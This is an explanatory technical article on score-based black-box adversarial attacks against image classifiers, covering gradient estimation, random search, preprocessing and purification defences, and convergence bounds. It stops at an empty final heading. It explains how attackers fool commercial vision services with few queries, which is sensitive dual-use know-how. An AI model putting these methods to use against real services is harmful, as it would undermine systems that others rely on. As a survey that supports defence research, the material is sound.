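# Gradient estimation in score-based black-box attacks, and how input transformations change the speed and outcome of the attack

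## What does a score-based attacker see, and what is it trying to do?

A score-based black-box attack tries to fool a machine-learning classifier using only the scores it returns. The attacker starts with an input that the classifier gets right, usually an image, and looks for a slightly altered copy that it gets wrong, called an adversarial example. The attack is "black-box" because the attacker cannot see the model's weights, architecture or training data. In each query, the attacker sends one input and receives a score for each class. Image-recognition services that sell access over the internet are natural targets, and *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) points to successful attacks on two of them, Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision.

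Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and transform the image before it is classified, by blurring it, rounding its values, adding random noise, or using a neural network to try to clean it. This can slow the attack down or speed it up, but the speed alone doesn't show whether an adversarial example still exists.

The altered copy has to stay close to the original, because otherwise the attacker could send a picture of something else. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) define an adversarial example in the usual way, as any input within distance R of an original input x that the classifier mislabels. R is the perturbation budget. The distance is a stand-in for "a person would see the same thing", which is hard to model or test directly, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe in *Feature Squeezing*.

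Most papers measure the change to an image with one of two distances. Both treat the image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) allow an ℓ∞ change of 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual 255-step scale for a colour channel. Under ℓ2, they allow 1 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes, and 5 for ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in a thousand classes.

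These budgets permit different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 0.05 produces an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget of 1. Changing one colour channel of one pixel from zero to full brightness stays within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

### What comes back from a query

The difficulty of an attack depends mostly on what the attacker can access. An attacker with the model's weights (the white-box setting) can compute exactly how each pixel affects each score. A score-based attacker sees only the scores, either as probabilities that add up to 1 or as logits, the raw outputs from which the classifier computes those probabilities. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. An attacker can also attack a substitute model, using few or no queries to the real one, and hope that the result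 carries over, but that is a different kind of attack with different defences.

An attacker who sees scores needs far fewer queries than one who sees only labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) puts the number needed at dozens for a strong score-based attack and thousands for a label-only attack. In the *PuriDefense* experiments, an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 94.8% of clean images correctly. After 2,500 queries per image with the same ℓ∞ budget, its accuracy was 0.9% under the score-based Square attack and 72.6% under HopSkipJump, a leading label-only attack. Scores give the attacker more information because they move a little with almost every change to the image, whereas a label changes only when the image crosses a boundary between classes.

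### The margin loss

To use the scores, the attacker boils them down to one number that measures how far the classifier is from making a mistake. The common choice is the margin loss. Write s(x, j) for the score of class j on input x, and y for the true class. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, the loss is

f(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, j) over all j ≠ y,

the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds when f falls below zero. In a targeted attack the classifier has to output one particular wrong class h, and the loss becomes

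f(x) = max s(x, j) over all j ≠ h − s(x, h),

that is, the best score among the other classes minus the score of h.

Suppose a classifier knows three classes and the original image shows a cat.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Untargeted loss | Targeted loss, aiming for fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Altered image | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.41 − 0.44 = −0.03 | 0.44 − 0.15 = 0.29 |

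The altered image is already a success for the untargeted attacker, because "dog" now has the highest score. The attacker who wants the model to output "fox" is only about halfway to that goal.

Papers define y and the loss slightly differently. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) typically takes y to be the label the classifier gave the original image, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true one. Javeri and colleagues write the loss as the top score minus the runner-up, whichever classes those are. This matches the formula above as long as the true class has the top score. Once another class overtakes it, their loss is still positive or zero, so it can't be used to test whether the attack has succeeded.

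### Going downhill without a map

Making f small while staying within the budget is a constrained optimisation problem, and the standard tool for it is projected gradient descent. The gradient of f at a point is the list of slopes of f, one for each number in the image, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. The attacker steps the other way and then, if the step has left the permitted region, moves back to the nearest point inside it:

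xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ − η g(xₜ)).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, g(xₜ) is the gradient at that image, η is the step size and Proj moves the image back inside the budget. Under ℓ∞, the projection is clipping. If a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.05 and a step takes the pixel to 0.57, the projection returns it to 0.55. Under ℓ2, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is R. Many ℓ∞ attacks also replace the gradient with its sign, so every number in the image moves by the same amount before clipping.

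All of this requires the gradient g. A white-box attacker computes it by working backwards through the layers of the network, which requires the weights. A score-based attacker can evaluate f at any image, using one query each time, but has no formula to differentiate, so it needs a substitute for g. The two main substitutes are an estimate of the gradient from differences between scores, and random search, which tries a change and keeps it if the loss falls. Optimisation that uses only function values is called zeroth-order optimisation. Both substitutes compare f at two nearby images, so a defence that corrupts the comparison can interfere with either.

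### Counting queries and successes

Queries cost money and may attract attention, so experiments cap them at a number called the query budget. The main experiments of Qin et al. and Dashtbani et al. use a budget of 10,000 per image, while *PuriDefense* reports results at 200 and 2,500. A claim that a defence works means little without the query budget, because an attack that fails at 200 queries may well succeed at 2,500.

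The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within both budgets. Some papers instead report the failure rate, which is 100% minus the success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so it also counts mistakes the classifier makes without an attack. The two measures can rank defences differently. If defence A labels 95% of clean images correctly and the attack succeeds on 20% of those, its robust accuracy is 76%. If defence B labels 80% of clean images correctly and the attack succeeds on 10% of those, its robust accuracy is 72%. Defence B has the lower attack success rate but also the lower robust accuracy.

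The mean number of queries per successful attack is easy to misread because it leaves out every attack that failed. Random logit scaling, a defence that multiplies the logits by a random factor before returning the scores, provides an example. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, the Bandit attack succeeded on every image and needed 213 queries on average. With the strongest version of the defence, its success rate dropped to 1.56%, and the average dropped to 4.4 queries because it covered only the few images on which the attack succeeded almost immediately. If each failed attack used its full 10,000 queries, the average over all images would be about 9,800.

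### Putting a transformation in front of the classifier

An input transformation m is any step that changes the input before the classifier receives it. The attacker sends x, the classifier works on m(x), and the loss that the attacker can measure is

F(x) = f(m(x)).

To the attacker, the transformation and the classifier are a single black box. The perturbation budget still applies to x, the image the attacker sends, and the attack now succeeds if it finds an x within the budget whose transformed version the classifier gets wrong.

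Random logit scaling, by contrast, changes the scores after the classifier has produced them. Fu and colleagues distinguish this kind of postprocessing from preprocessing, and note that preprocessing has a drawback, since the classifier may label m(x) differently from x even when nobody is attacking. Xu and colleagues found that a small median filter reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%.

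Transformations are either fixed or random, and either handwritten or learned from data by a neural network. A fixed transformation always turns the same input into the same output, so the attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query, while under a random one the same image can get different scores each time. A learned transformation meant to remove adversarial perturbations is called a purifier.

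| | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | Spatial smoothing, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, resizing to a set size | Gaussian noise, random cropping and rescaling |
| Learned | DISCO in its default form, score-based purifier without added noise, PurSAMERE | DISCO with a random number of stages, PuriDefense, score-based purifier with added noise, diffusion purifiers |

Spatial smoothing blurs the image. Xu and colleagues use a median version, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours in a small window. This removes isolated odd pixels and keeps edges fairly sharp. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, so 0.52 and 0.55 both become 0.57.

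JPEG compression discards fine detail that the eye hardly notices, which can include small perturbations. Resizing changes the image's scale, and cropping first also shifts its contents, so the perturbation is no longer where the attacker put it. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) crop 30 random squares from each image, enlarge them to full size and average the classifier's predictions.

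Gaussian noise is the simplest of the random methods. The defence of Qin and colleagues adds an independent random number to every value in the image and draws new numbers for each query. Their standard deviation, ν, measures the defender's noise. Typical settings are 0.01 and 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The learned methods try to rebuild the image. DISCO (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022) is a local implicit purifier, a network that predicts a clean colour for each pixel from features of its immediate neighbourhood. Ho and Vasconcelos train it on pairs of attacked and clean images. It is fixed by default, but they also chain several copies together and randomly vary the number of copies from image to image. PuriDefense keeps a pool of similar purifiers, cuts the image into patches and sends each patch to a randomly chosen purifier. This makes the output unpredictable and takes roughly as much computation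 as running a single purifier.

In score-based purifiers, "score" means the direction in which an image would have to change to become more typical of the training data (formally, the gradient of the log of the data density). It is unrelated to the classifier's score. In *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) train a network to supply that direction and move the image along it in a series of small steps. The steps are fixed, and Yoon and colleagues found that without added noise the method was vulnerable to a strong attack on the full purification process. They therefore add Gaussian noise to the image first, which makes the procedure random.

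Diffusion purifiers take the same approach further. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add enough noise to mask the perturbation, then use an image-generating model to remove noise step by step until a clean image remains. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the content of the image. Newer work such as *NADD* (2026) still aims to ease this trade-off.

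Learned purifiers can also be deterministic. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) search near the incoming image for a version that a denoising network can reconstruct well from noisy copies, reusing the same noise samples every time to make the result reproducible. They avoid randomness because they think it can make a purifier look more robust than it is. *PuriDefense*, by contrast, attributes the weakness of single purifiers to their lack of randomness. The papers disagree partly because Hoang and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the weights and even the random numbers, while *PuriDefense* considers one who can only query the model.

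### How steep the loss can be

The theory of these attacks leans on one further quantity, the Lipschitz constant L₀, which is the most that a function's value can change per unit of distance moved:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L₀ ‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

If L₀ is 2, moving the image by a distance of 0.1 can change the margin loss by at most 0.2. The cat image above started with a loss of 0.50, so with this L₀ any adversarial example would be at least 0.25 away from it.

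Transformations can also have Lipschitz constants, measured using the distance between two outputs instead of the difference between two values. Halving the contrast of every image halves the distance between any two of them, which gives a constant of 0.5. Constants multiply when one function feeds into another, so L₀ for the defended loss F is at most L₀ for f times L₀ for m. Bit-depth reduction has no finite Lipschitz constant, because rounding makes the output jump. With eight levels, changing a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its rounded value from 0.43 to 0.57, and any move across 0.50, however small, can cause the same jump.

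## How can a gradient be estimated from scores alone?

An attacker can measure the slope of the loss in any one direction by taking a small step that way, checking how much the loss has changed and dividing by the length of the step. The most direct way to build up the whole gradient is to do this for each number in the image in turn. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea. For the i-th number in the image, they step both ways and compute

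ĝᵢ = [f(x + μeᵢ) − f(x − μeᵢ)] / 2μ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and μ is the probe size, which they set to 0.0001. If raising one colour value by 0.0001 gives a loss of 0.50003 and lowering it by 0.0001 gives 0.49997, the slope is 0.00006 / 0.0002 = 0.3.

Each slope requires two queries. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that many of these papers attack, takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, so estimating a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. A limit of 10,000 queries would cover less than 2% of them. Stepping only one way and reusing f(x) as the other value would roughly halve the number of queries, but that is still far too many.

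Chen and colleagues therefore pick 128 numbers at a time, measure their slopes with 256 queries, and change only those numbers. On large images they favour regions where earlier changes have been biggest, which tend to lie near the main object. They also take logarithms of the scores, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, ran the attack on 50 ImageNet images with a target class for each. It succeeded on 76% of them but still needed 2.2 million queries on average.

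### Probing every number at once

A cheaper approach is to change the whole image in a random direction. The attacker draws a list u of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, where d is the number of numbers in the image, and computes

ĝ = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u.

The fraction is the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector that points along u if the loss rose and opposite to u if it fell.

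One such arrow looks little like the gradient, but the average over all possible u is exactly right when the loss is linear. Let f(x) = a·x + c, where a·x means a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … and so on. The gradient is then a at every point. The difference f(x + μu) − f(x) equals μ(a·u), so the estimate is (a·u)u, and its i-th entry is

a₁u₁uᵢ + a₂u₂uᵢ + … + a_d u_d uᵢ.

The average of uⱼuᵢ is 1 when j = i and 0 when j and i differ, because the two numbers are then independent and each averages 0. Only the j = i term remains, and its average is aᵢ. For a curved loss, the estimate's average is the gradient of the smoothed loss f_μ, which is the average of f over Gaussian steps of size μ.

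Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use a symmetric version:

ĝ = [f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)] / 2μ · u.

The formula comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods that optimise the average loss over a cloud of points instead of the loss at one point. With a Gaussian cloud centred on the current image, NES reduces to this formula. An older method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), also uses a symmetric difference, but usually sets each entry of u to +1 or −1 at random. The argument for the linear loss still holds, because those entries also have mean 0 and variance 1.

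The NES attack used μ = 0.001 and estimated each gradient from 50 probes, in 25 opposite pairs. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to measure a single full gradient by changing one input value at a time.

With q random directions, the one-sided form requires q + 1 queries, since all directions use the same f(x), and the symmetric form requires 2q. The number of queries does not depend on image size in either form, which is why *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses the symmetric Gaussian estimator against networks that read text from full-resolution document scans. The accuracy of the estimate does depend on image size.

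### How accurate is the average of q directions?

For an attacker, the useful measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a linear loss scaled so that a has length 1, this cosine follows from two averages.

The first average is the inner product of the estimate with a. For one direction, this is (a·u)², which has a mean of 1, so the average of q estimates also has a mean inner product of 1 with a.

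The second is the squared length of the estimate. For one direction it is (a·u)²‖u‖². Split u into its component along a, which is z = a·u, and d − 1 components at right angles to a. The component along a contributes z⁴, which averages 3 for a Gaussian, and each of the others contributes 1 on average, for a total of d + 2. Estimates from two different directions are independent and each averages a, so their inner product averages 1. There are q(q − 1) such pairs, counting both orders, so the average of q estimates has a mean squared length of

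[q(d + 2) + q(q − 1)] / q² = (q + d + 1) / q.

Dividing the mean inner product by the square root of the mean squared length gives the typical cosine:

cosine ≈ √(q / (q + d + 1)).

| Directions q | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 299-pixel colour image (d = 268,203) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

At 100 directions, the estimate is about 80 degrees away from the true gradient on CIFAR-10 and 89 degrees away on the larger image. Random directions can give a rough estimate with few queries, but they are an inefficient way to get an accurate one. Even with q = d directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.71, whereas changing one input number at a time would recover the gradient of a linear loss exactly with d + 1 queries.

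*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) compares NES with least squares, which uses the same queries but takes the shortest vector consistent with every measured slope. The paper argues that least squares is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance, and that NES nearly matches it when q is much smaller than d. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image, the paper's explicit bound on the gap between the methods exceeds the largest possible gap, so it can't establish that they are close. Each estimate's cosine with the true gradient gives better evidence. For least squares the cosine is about √(q/d), which is 0.180 for 100 directions on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.178 for the plain average used by NES.

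### Why such a poor direction still works

On a linear loss with gradient a, a step of length s against an estimate whose cosine with a is c lowers the loss by s × c × ‖a‖. With a cosine of 0.18, the decrease is 18% of what a step of the same length against the true gradient would produce. The estimate never points away from the true gradient on a linear loss, because its inner product with a is an average of the squares (a·u)², which can't be negative. On a curved loss, the step has to be short enough that the curvature doesn't cancel the decrease.

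The errors also tend to cancel across steps, because each step uses fresh random directions while the useful component keeps pointing the same way. On a linear loss, T steps with q directions each add up to one step with Tq directions. The median NES attack used 11,550 queries, or 5,775 directions at two queries each. If the loss were linear and the attack took plain gradient steps, the cosine with the true gradient would rise from 0.01 for a single estimate to about 0.15 for the whole path.

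Classifiers are also easy to fool with a rough gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were right. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. A single estimate from 100 directions would do worse. Its cosine similarity of 0.02 with the true gradient corresponds to about 50.6% correct signs if the gradient's entries follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so the attacker still needs many steps.

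### Estimating only the signs

ZO-signSGD, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle*, averages one-sided estimates and uses only the sign of each entry:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η sign(ĝ).

Using only the sign of each entry in the gradient estimate limits the damage from outliers, since an entry that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves its pixel no further than any other entry would. Liu and colleagues show that, in theory, this method needs √d times as many iterations as the same method with true gradients.

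Averaging the gradient estimates and then taking the sign can give a different result from taking the sign of each estimate and then a majority vote. Suppose the estimates for one entry of the gradient are +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Their average is −0.1, so the correct sign is negative, but a majority vote would nearly always come out positive. In attacks on one image from each class of CIFAR-10, averaging first took a mean of 250 iterations, compared with 389 for voting.

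In the same test, a version of NES that also used signs took 363 iterations. All the methods had 10 queries per iteration, enough for nine one-sided directions but only five symmetric ones. By the cosine formula, nine directions give an estimate about a third better than five, which probably explains much of the gap. The two attacks are otherwise similar, and *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) describes the NES attack as a projected version of ZO-signSGD.

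SignHunter, from Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), searches for the signs of the gradient's entries without estimating any slopes. It starts with a guess at all d signs and moves the image by the full perturbation budget in that direction. It then flips all the signs at once, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on down to single entries, keeping a flip only if it improves the attack's loss. If the loss is linear, each entry contributes independently, so every sign is correct when the search ends, after about 2d queries.

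The attack usually succeeds long before that, because each early flip settles thousands of signs at once by a kind of weighted vote. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, SignHunter fooled an undefended classifier on every image with an average of 12 queries, under a generous ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It was less dominant under ℓ2, where an attacker may do best by changing a few pixels a lot, because SignHunter has to change all pixels equally.

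### Choosing the probe size

A smaller probe follows the slope at x more closely, but it also produces a smaller difference in the scores, which rounding can swamp. Take a one-sided measurement of a single slope, and suppose each loss value is off by up to s. The difference between two values is then off by up to 2s, and dividing by μ turns this into an error of up to 2s/μ. Curvature adds an error of up to Mμ/2, where M is the largest second derivative along the step. The total,

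2s/μ + Mμ/2,

is smallest at μ = 2√(s/M). With M = 1 and s = 0.0000001, roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, the best probe size is about 0.0006. If the service rounds its scores so that the loss is off by up to 0.0005, the best probe size rises to about 0.045. Random noise in the scores pushes it up in the same way.

Symmetric differences remove much of the curvature error. For example, the slope of t² at t = 0.1 is 0.2. A one-sided difference with a step of 0.1 gives (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.1 = 0.3, while a symmetric difference gives the exact slope, (0.04 − 0) / 0.2 = 0.2. With Gaussian directions, the error that symmetric differences remove also averages out in the one-sided form, because u and −u are equally likely, but it adds scatter when q is small. Averaging does not remove the gap between the gradient of the smoothed loss and the gradient of f, which grows with μ wherever the curvature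 changes.

Tu and colleagues bound the mean squared error of an averaged one-sided estimate by the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the probe size μ and a part proportional to μ². The bound assumes exact scores, so taken alone it would favour the smallest possible probe. Estimates can be unreliable even when the scores are exact. *NATTACK* (2019), which introduced an attack that learns a distribution of adversarial examples, reported that the NES attack worked much better on some networks than on others. It suggests that this is probably because the estimates are unstable on networks whose loss isn't smooth.

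Published values of the probe size μ are hard to compare because μ multiplies directions of very different lengths. A Gaussian direction has a length of about √d, where d is the number of input values, or about 518 for a 299×299 colour image.

| Attack | Direction of a probe | Step setting | ℓ2 distance moved on a 299-pixel colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | One number | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| ZO-signSGD | Random, length 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
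| NES | Gaussian | 0.001 | About 0.5 |
| SignHunter | +1 or −1 in every entry | 0.05, the whole ℓ∞ budget | About 26 |

SignHunter probes the loss at corners of the permitted region. These corners are far too far from x to give the slope there, but each is an image the attacker could use and may already be an adversarial example.

### Using what the attacker already knows

Under the cosine formula, an attack can get a better direction only by making more queries or by searching a space with fewer dimensions. The second is possible because the gradients of image classifiers have regularities, two of which Ilyas and colleagues measured in *Prior Convictions*. Gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so a gradient reduced to one value per square tile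 still points in much the same direction as the original.

The Bandits attack keeps an estimate v of the gradient and carries it from round to round, since gradients at successive steps tend to be similar. In each round it draws a random direction u, measures the loss after a small step along v + δu and another along v − δu, where δ is a small constant, and shifts v towards whichever gave the higher loss. It then moves the image along v. Each round takes two queries. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attack keeps v constant within each tile of 6 × 6 pixels.

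Tiles of this size reduce the number of dimensions from 268,203 to about 7,500. With 100 directions, the formula gives a cosine of √(100 / 7,601), or about 0.11, between the estimate and the tiled gradient, compared with 0.02 in the full space. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.11 times the cosine between the tiled and true gradients, so tiling helps if the tiled and true gradients have a cosine above roughly 0.17.

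Against Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ budget and at most 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits on 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, NES needed 1,735 queries on average and Bandits 703. Carrying v over from step to step, without tiles, cut the failure rate to 11.6%, so each regularity accounted for a good part of the improvement. But against VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, Bandits failed more often than NES under ℓ2 (17.2% versus 11.6%), with settings tuned for Inception-v3.

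AutoZOOM reduces the dimension by searching over a small perturbation, which a decoder enlarges to full size before it is added to the image. The decoder is either a bilinear resizer, which fills in the new pixels by blending their neighbours, or half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. Tu and colleagues train the autoencoder on other, unlabelled images, which uses no queries. In the ImageNet attacks, the small perturbation has 1.15% of the original dimensions.

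| Attack on 50 ImageNet images, with target classes | Success rate | Mean queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO with resizer | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO with autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM with resizer | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM with autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

All four attacks worked in the reduced space, so most of the saving in the table comes from probing along random directions instead of one coordinate at a time. AutoZOOM uses one random direction per step until it first succeeds, then averages several to make the perturbation smaller. It also needed the reduced space, without which the attack on ImageNet had not succeeded after 200,000 queries. The autoencoder saved only 5% over a simple resizer.

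A small search space may not contain an adversarial example, so Chen and colleagues start with a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and move up to 64 × 64 when the loss stops falling.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces ZoAR, an estimator with lower variance, and tests it in an attack on an MNIST classifier. With the ZO-AdaMM update rule, ZoAR succeeded in 5.92 times fewer iterations than ordinary zeroth-order optimisation. The advantage was smaller with an update rule that already reduces variance. MNIST images have only 784 pixel values, so this is an easy test for a method that has most difficulty with high-dimensional inputs.

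### Random search

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds on six older attacks to steer an image generator towards adversarial images. NES, ZO-signSGD and Bandits estimate a gradient, and SignHunter estimates its signs. SimBA and Square Attack are random searches. SimBA steps forwards or backwards along one direction from a fixed set and keeps the step if it helps.

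The two-point estimator uses the size of the difference f(x + μu) − f(x). Dashtbani and colleagues give a form of random search that uses only the sign of that difference, so the attacker never divides by μ.

Square Attack is the best known of these searches. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, begin the ℓ∞ version by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by the full budget R. Each iteration then does the following:

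1. Pick a square at a random position in the image.
2. For each colour channel, set the perturbation throughout the square to +R or −R at random.
3. Query the new image, and keep the change only if the margin loss is lower than the best so far.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. The attack always keeps every value in the image at one end of its permitted range, except in pixels that are already close to black or white, so it uses nearly the whole budget from the start. Solid squares suit convolutional networks, which process images in small patches and are especially sensitive to changes of this shape. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than SignHunter.

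Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square Attack partly to get around gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. Because it is efficient, it has also become a standard test for defences justified by arguments about gradient estimation, including PuriDefense. However, the convergence results for the Gaussian estimator don't apply to Square Attack, which uses neither a Gaussian direction nor a small probe. A separate convergence proof covers random search on smooth losses, but one of its assumptions doesn't directly hold for the squares used in the ℓ∞ attack. If a defence slows Square Attack down, it has disrupted comparisons between scores, which is only indirect evidence for a theorem about estimated gradients.

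## How many queries does the convergence theory require?

A convergence bound for the Gaussian estimator is a number of steps guaranteed to bring the attacker to a point where the loss is nearly flat. The standard bounds come from Nesterov's working paper *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011) and its journal version (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017). Gradient-free methods were decades old by then, but according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, no earlier bounds showed how the number of steps these methods need grows with the number of variables, d.

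Despite the title, both versions also cover losses that aren't convex (bowl-shaped), such as those of neural networks. If all we know about the loss is its Lipschitz constant L₀, the bound is of order

d³L₀⁵R / (εδ²)

steps. Here ε is the largest allowed gap between the loss f and the smoothed loss f_μ, and δ is the target for the squared length of the gradient of f_μ, averaged over the steps. Qin and colleagues build their analysis of random noise on this bound, and Guo and colleagues analyse the same estimator applied to f(m(x)). For a CIFAR-10 image, the bound comes to about 10¹⁶ queries.

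### Smoothing the loss

A Lipschitz loss can have kinks, where the gradient jumps, and a proof about gradient steps needs a gradient that changes gradually. Gaussian smoothing provides one. Writing E for the average over the random direction u,

f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu)].

For example, the slope of the one-dimensional function f(x) = |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The slope of its smoothed version f_μ rises gradually from −1 to 1 over an interval a few μ wide, but smoothing introduces a small error in the value, since f_μ(0) is about 0.8μ instead of 0.

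The one-sided estimator from the previous section is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of f_μ. To see why, write f_μ(x) as an average of f(y) over points y = x + μu, whose probability density is proportional to exp(−‖y − x‖²/2μ²). Moving x shifts the density and leaves f(y) alone, so only the density has to be differentiated. Its derivative is the density times (y − x)/μ², which equals u/μ. Therefore

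∇f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu) u] / μ = E[ (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ · u ].

The second equality holds because u has mean zero, so subtracting the constant f(x) doesn't change the average. Without the subtraction, though, a single estimate would be much noisier. With a loss of 0.5 and μ = 0.001, it would be about 500u, almost all of it noise.

The gap between f_μ and f follows from the Lipschitz constant. A probe moves the image by μ‖u‖, so it changes the loss by at most L₀μ‖u‖. The average length of u is at most √d, which gives

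|f_μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ μL₀√d.

The proof also needs to know how fast the gradient of f_μ can change. Compare it at two points x and y, using the same random u for both. The two losses f(x + μu) and f(y + μu) differ by at most L₀‖x − y‖. Multiplying by ‖u‖/μ and averaging shows that the gradient of f_μ has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L_μ = √d L₀/μ.

The 2011 version has an extra factor of 2 here because it bounds the difference with f(x) and f(y) already subtracted. Nesterov and Spokoiny dropped the subtraction from this step, which halves the final bound.

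Finally, the proof needs the average squared length of the estimate. The measured slope is at most L₀‖u‖, so the estimate is at most L₀‖u‖² long, and

E‖g‖² ≤ L₀² E‖u‖⁴ ≤ L₀²(d + 4)².

Nesterov gives an example where this is nearly exact. Let f(x) = ‖x‖, the distance from the origin, and probe at the origin. Every direction u gives a slope of ‖u‖, so the estimate's squared length is ‖u‖⁴, which averages d(d + 2).

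### From one step to a total

The attacker now repeats the update xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ is a fresh estimate from one random direction. A function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L_μ can rise above its straight-line approximation by at most ½L_μ times the squared length of the step, so

f_μ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f_μ(xₜ) − η ∇f_μ(xₜ)·gₜ + ½η²L_μ‖gₜ‖².

Averaging over the random direction replaces gₜ with ∇f_μ(xₜ) in the middle term. In the last term, put in the bound on the squared length, with d² for (d + 4)²:

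E f_μ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f_μ(xₜ) − η‖∇f_μ(xₜ)‖² + ½η²L_μd²L₀².

The middle term is the progress from moving downhill, and the last term is the damage that noise in the estimate can do. Halving the step size halves the progress but cuts the damage to a quarter.

Add up this inequality over T steps. The intermediate values of f_μ cancel, leaving only the total fall from start to finish. If the lowest point lies within distance R, that fall is at most L₀R. Dividing by Tη gives

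average of ‖∇f_μ‖² ≤ L₀R/(Tη) + ½ηL_μd²L₀².

The probe size is still free. To keep f_μ within ε of f, set μ = ε/(√d L₀). This makes L_μ equal to dL₀²/ε, and the right-hand side becomes

L₀R/(Tη) + ηd³L₀⁴/(2ε).

The d² comes from the noise in the estimate. One factor of √d comes from the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed gradient, and another from the small probe needed to keep f_μ close to f.

The sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at η = √(2εR/(d³L₀³T)). Its value is then √(2d³L₀⁵R/(εT)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

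T = 2d³L₀⁵R / (εδ²) = 2d³ × (L₀R/ε) × (L₀²/δ)².

The second form is easier to interpret. L₀R/ε is the ratio of the largest possible fall in the loss to the allowed smoothing error, and L₀²/δ is the ratio of the square of the steepest possible slope to the square of the target slope. Neither ratio depends on the units of the loss. When the defender adds no noise, the theorem of Qin and colleagues has the same constant.

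### The bound in numbers

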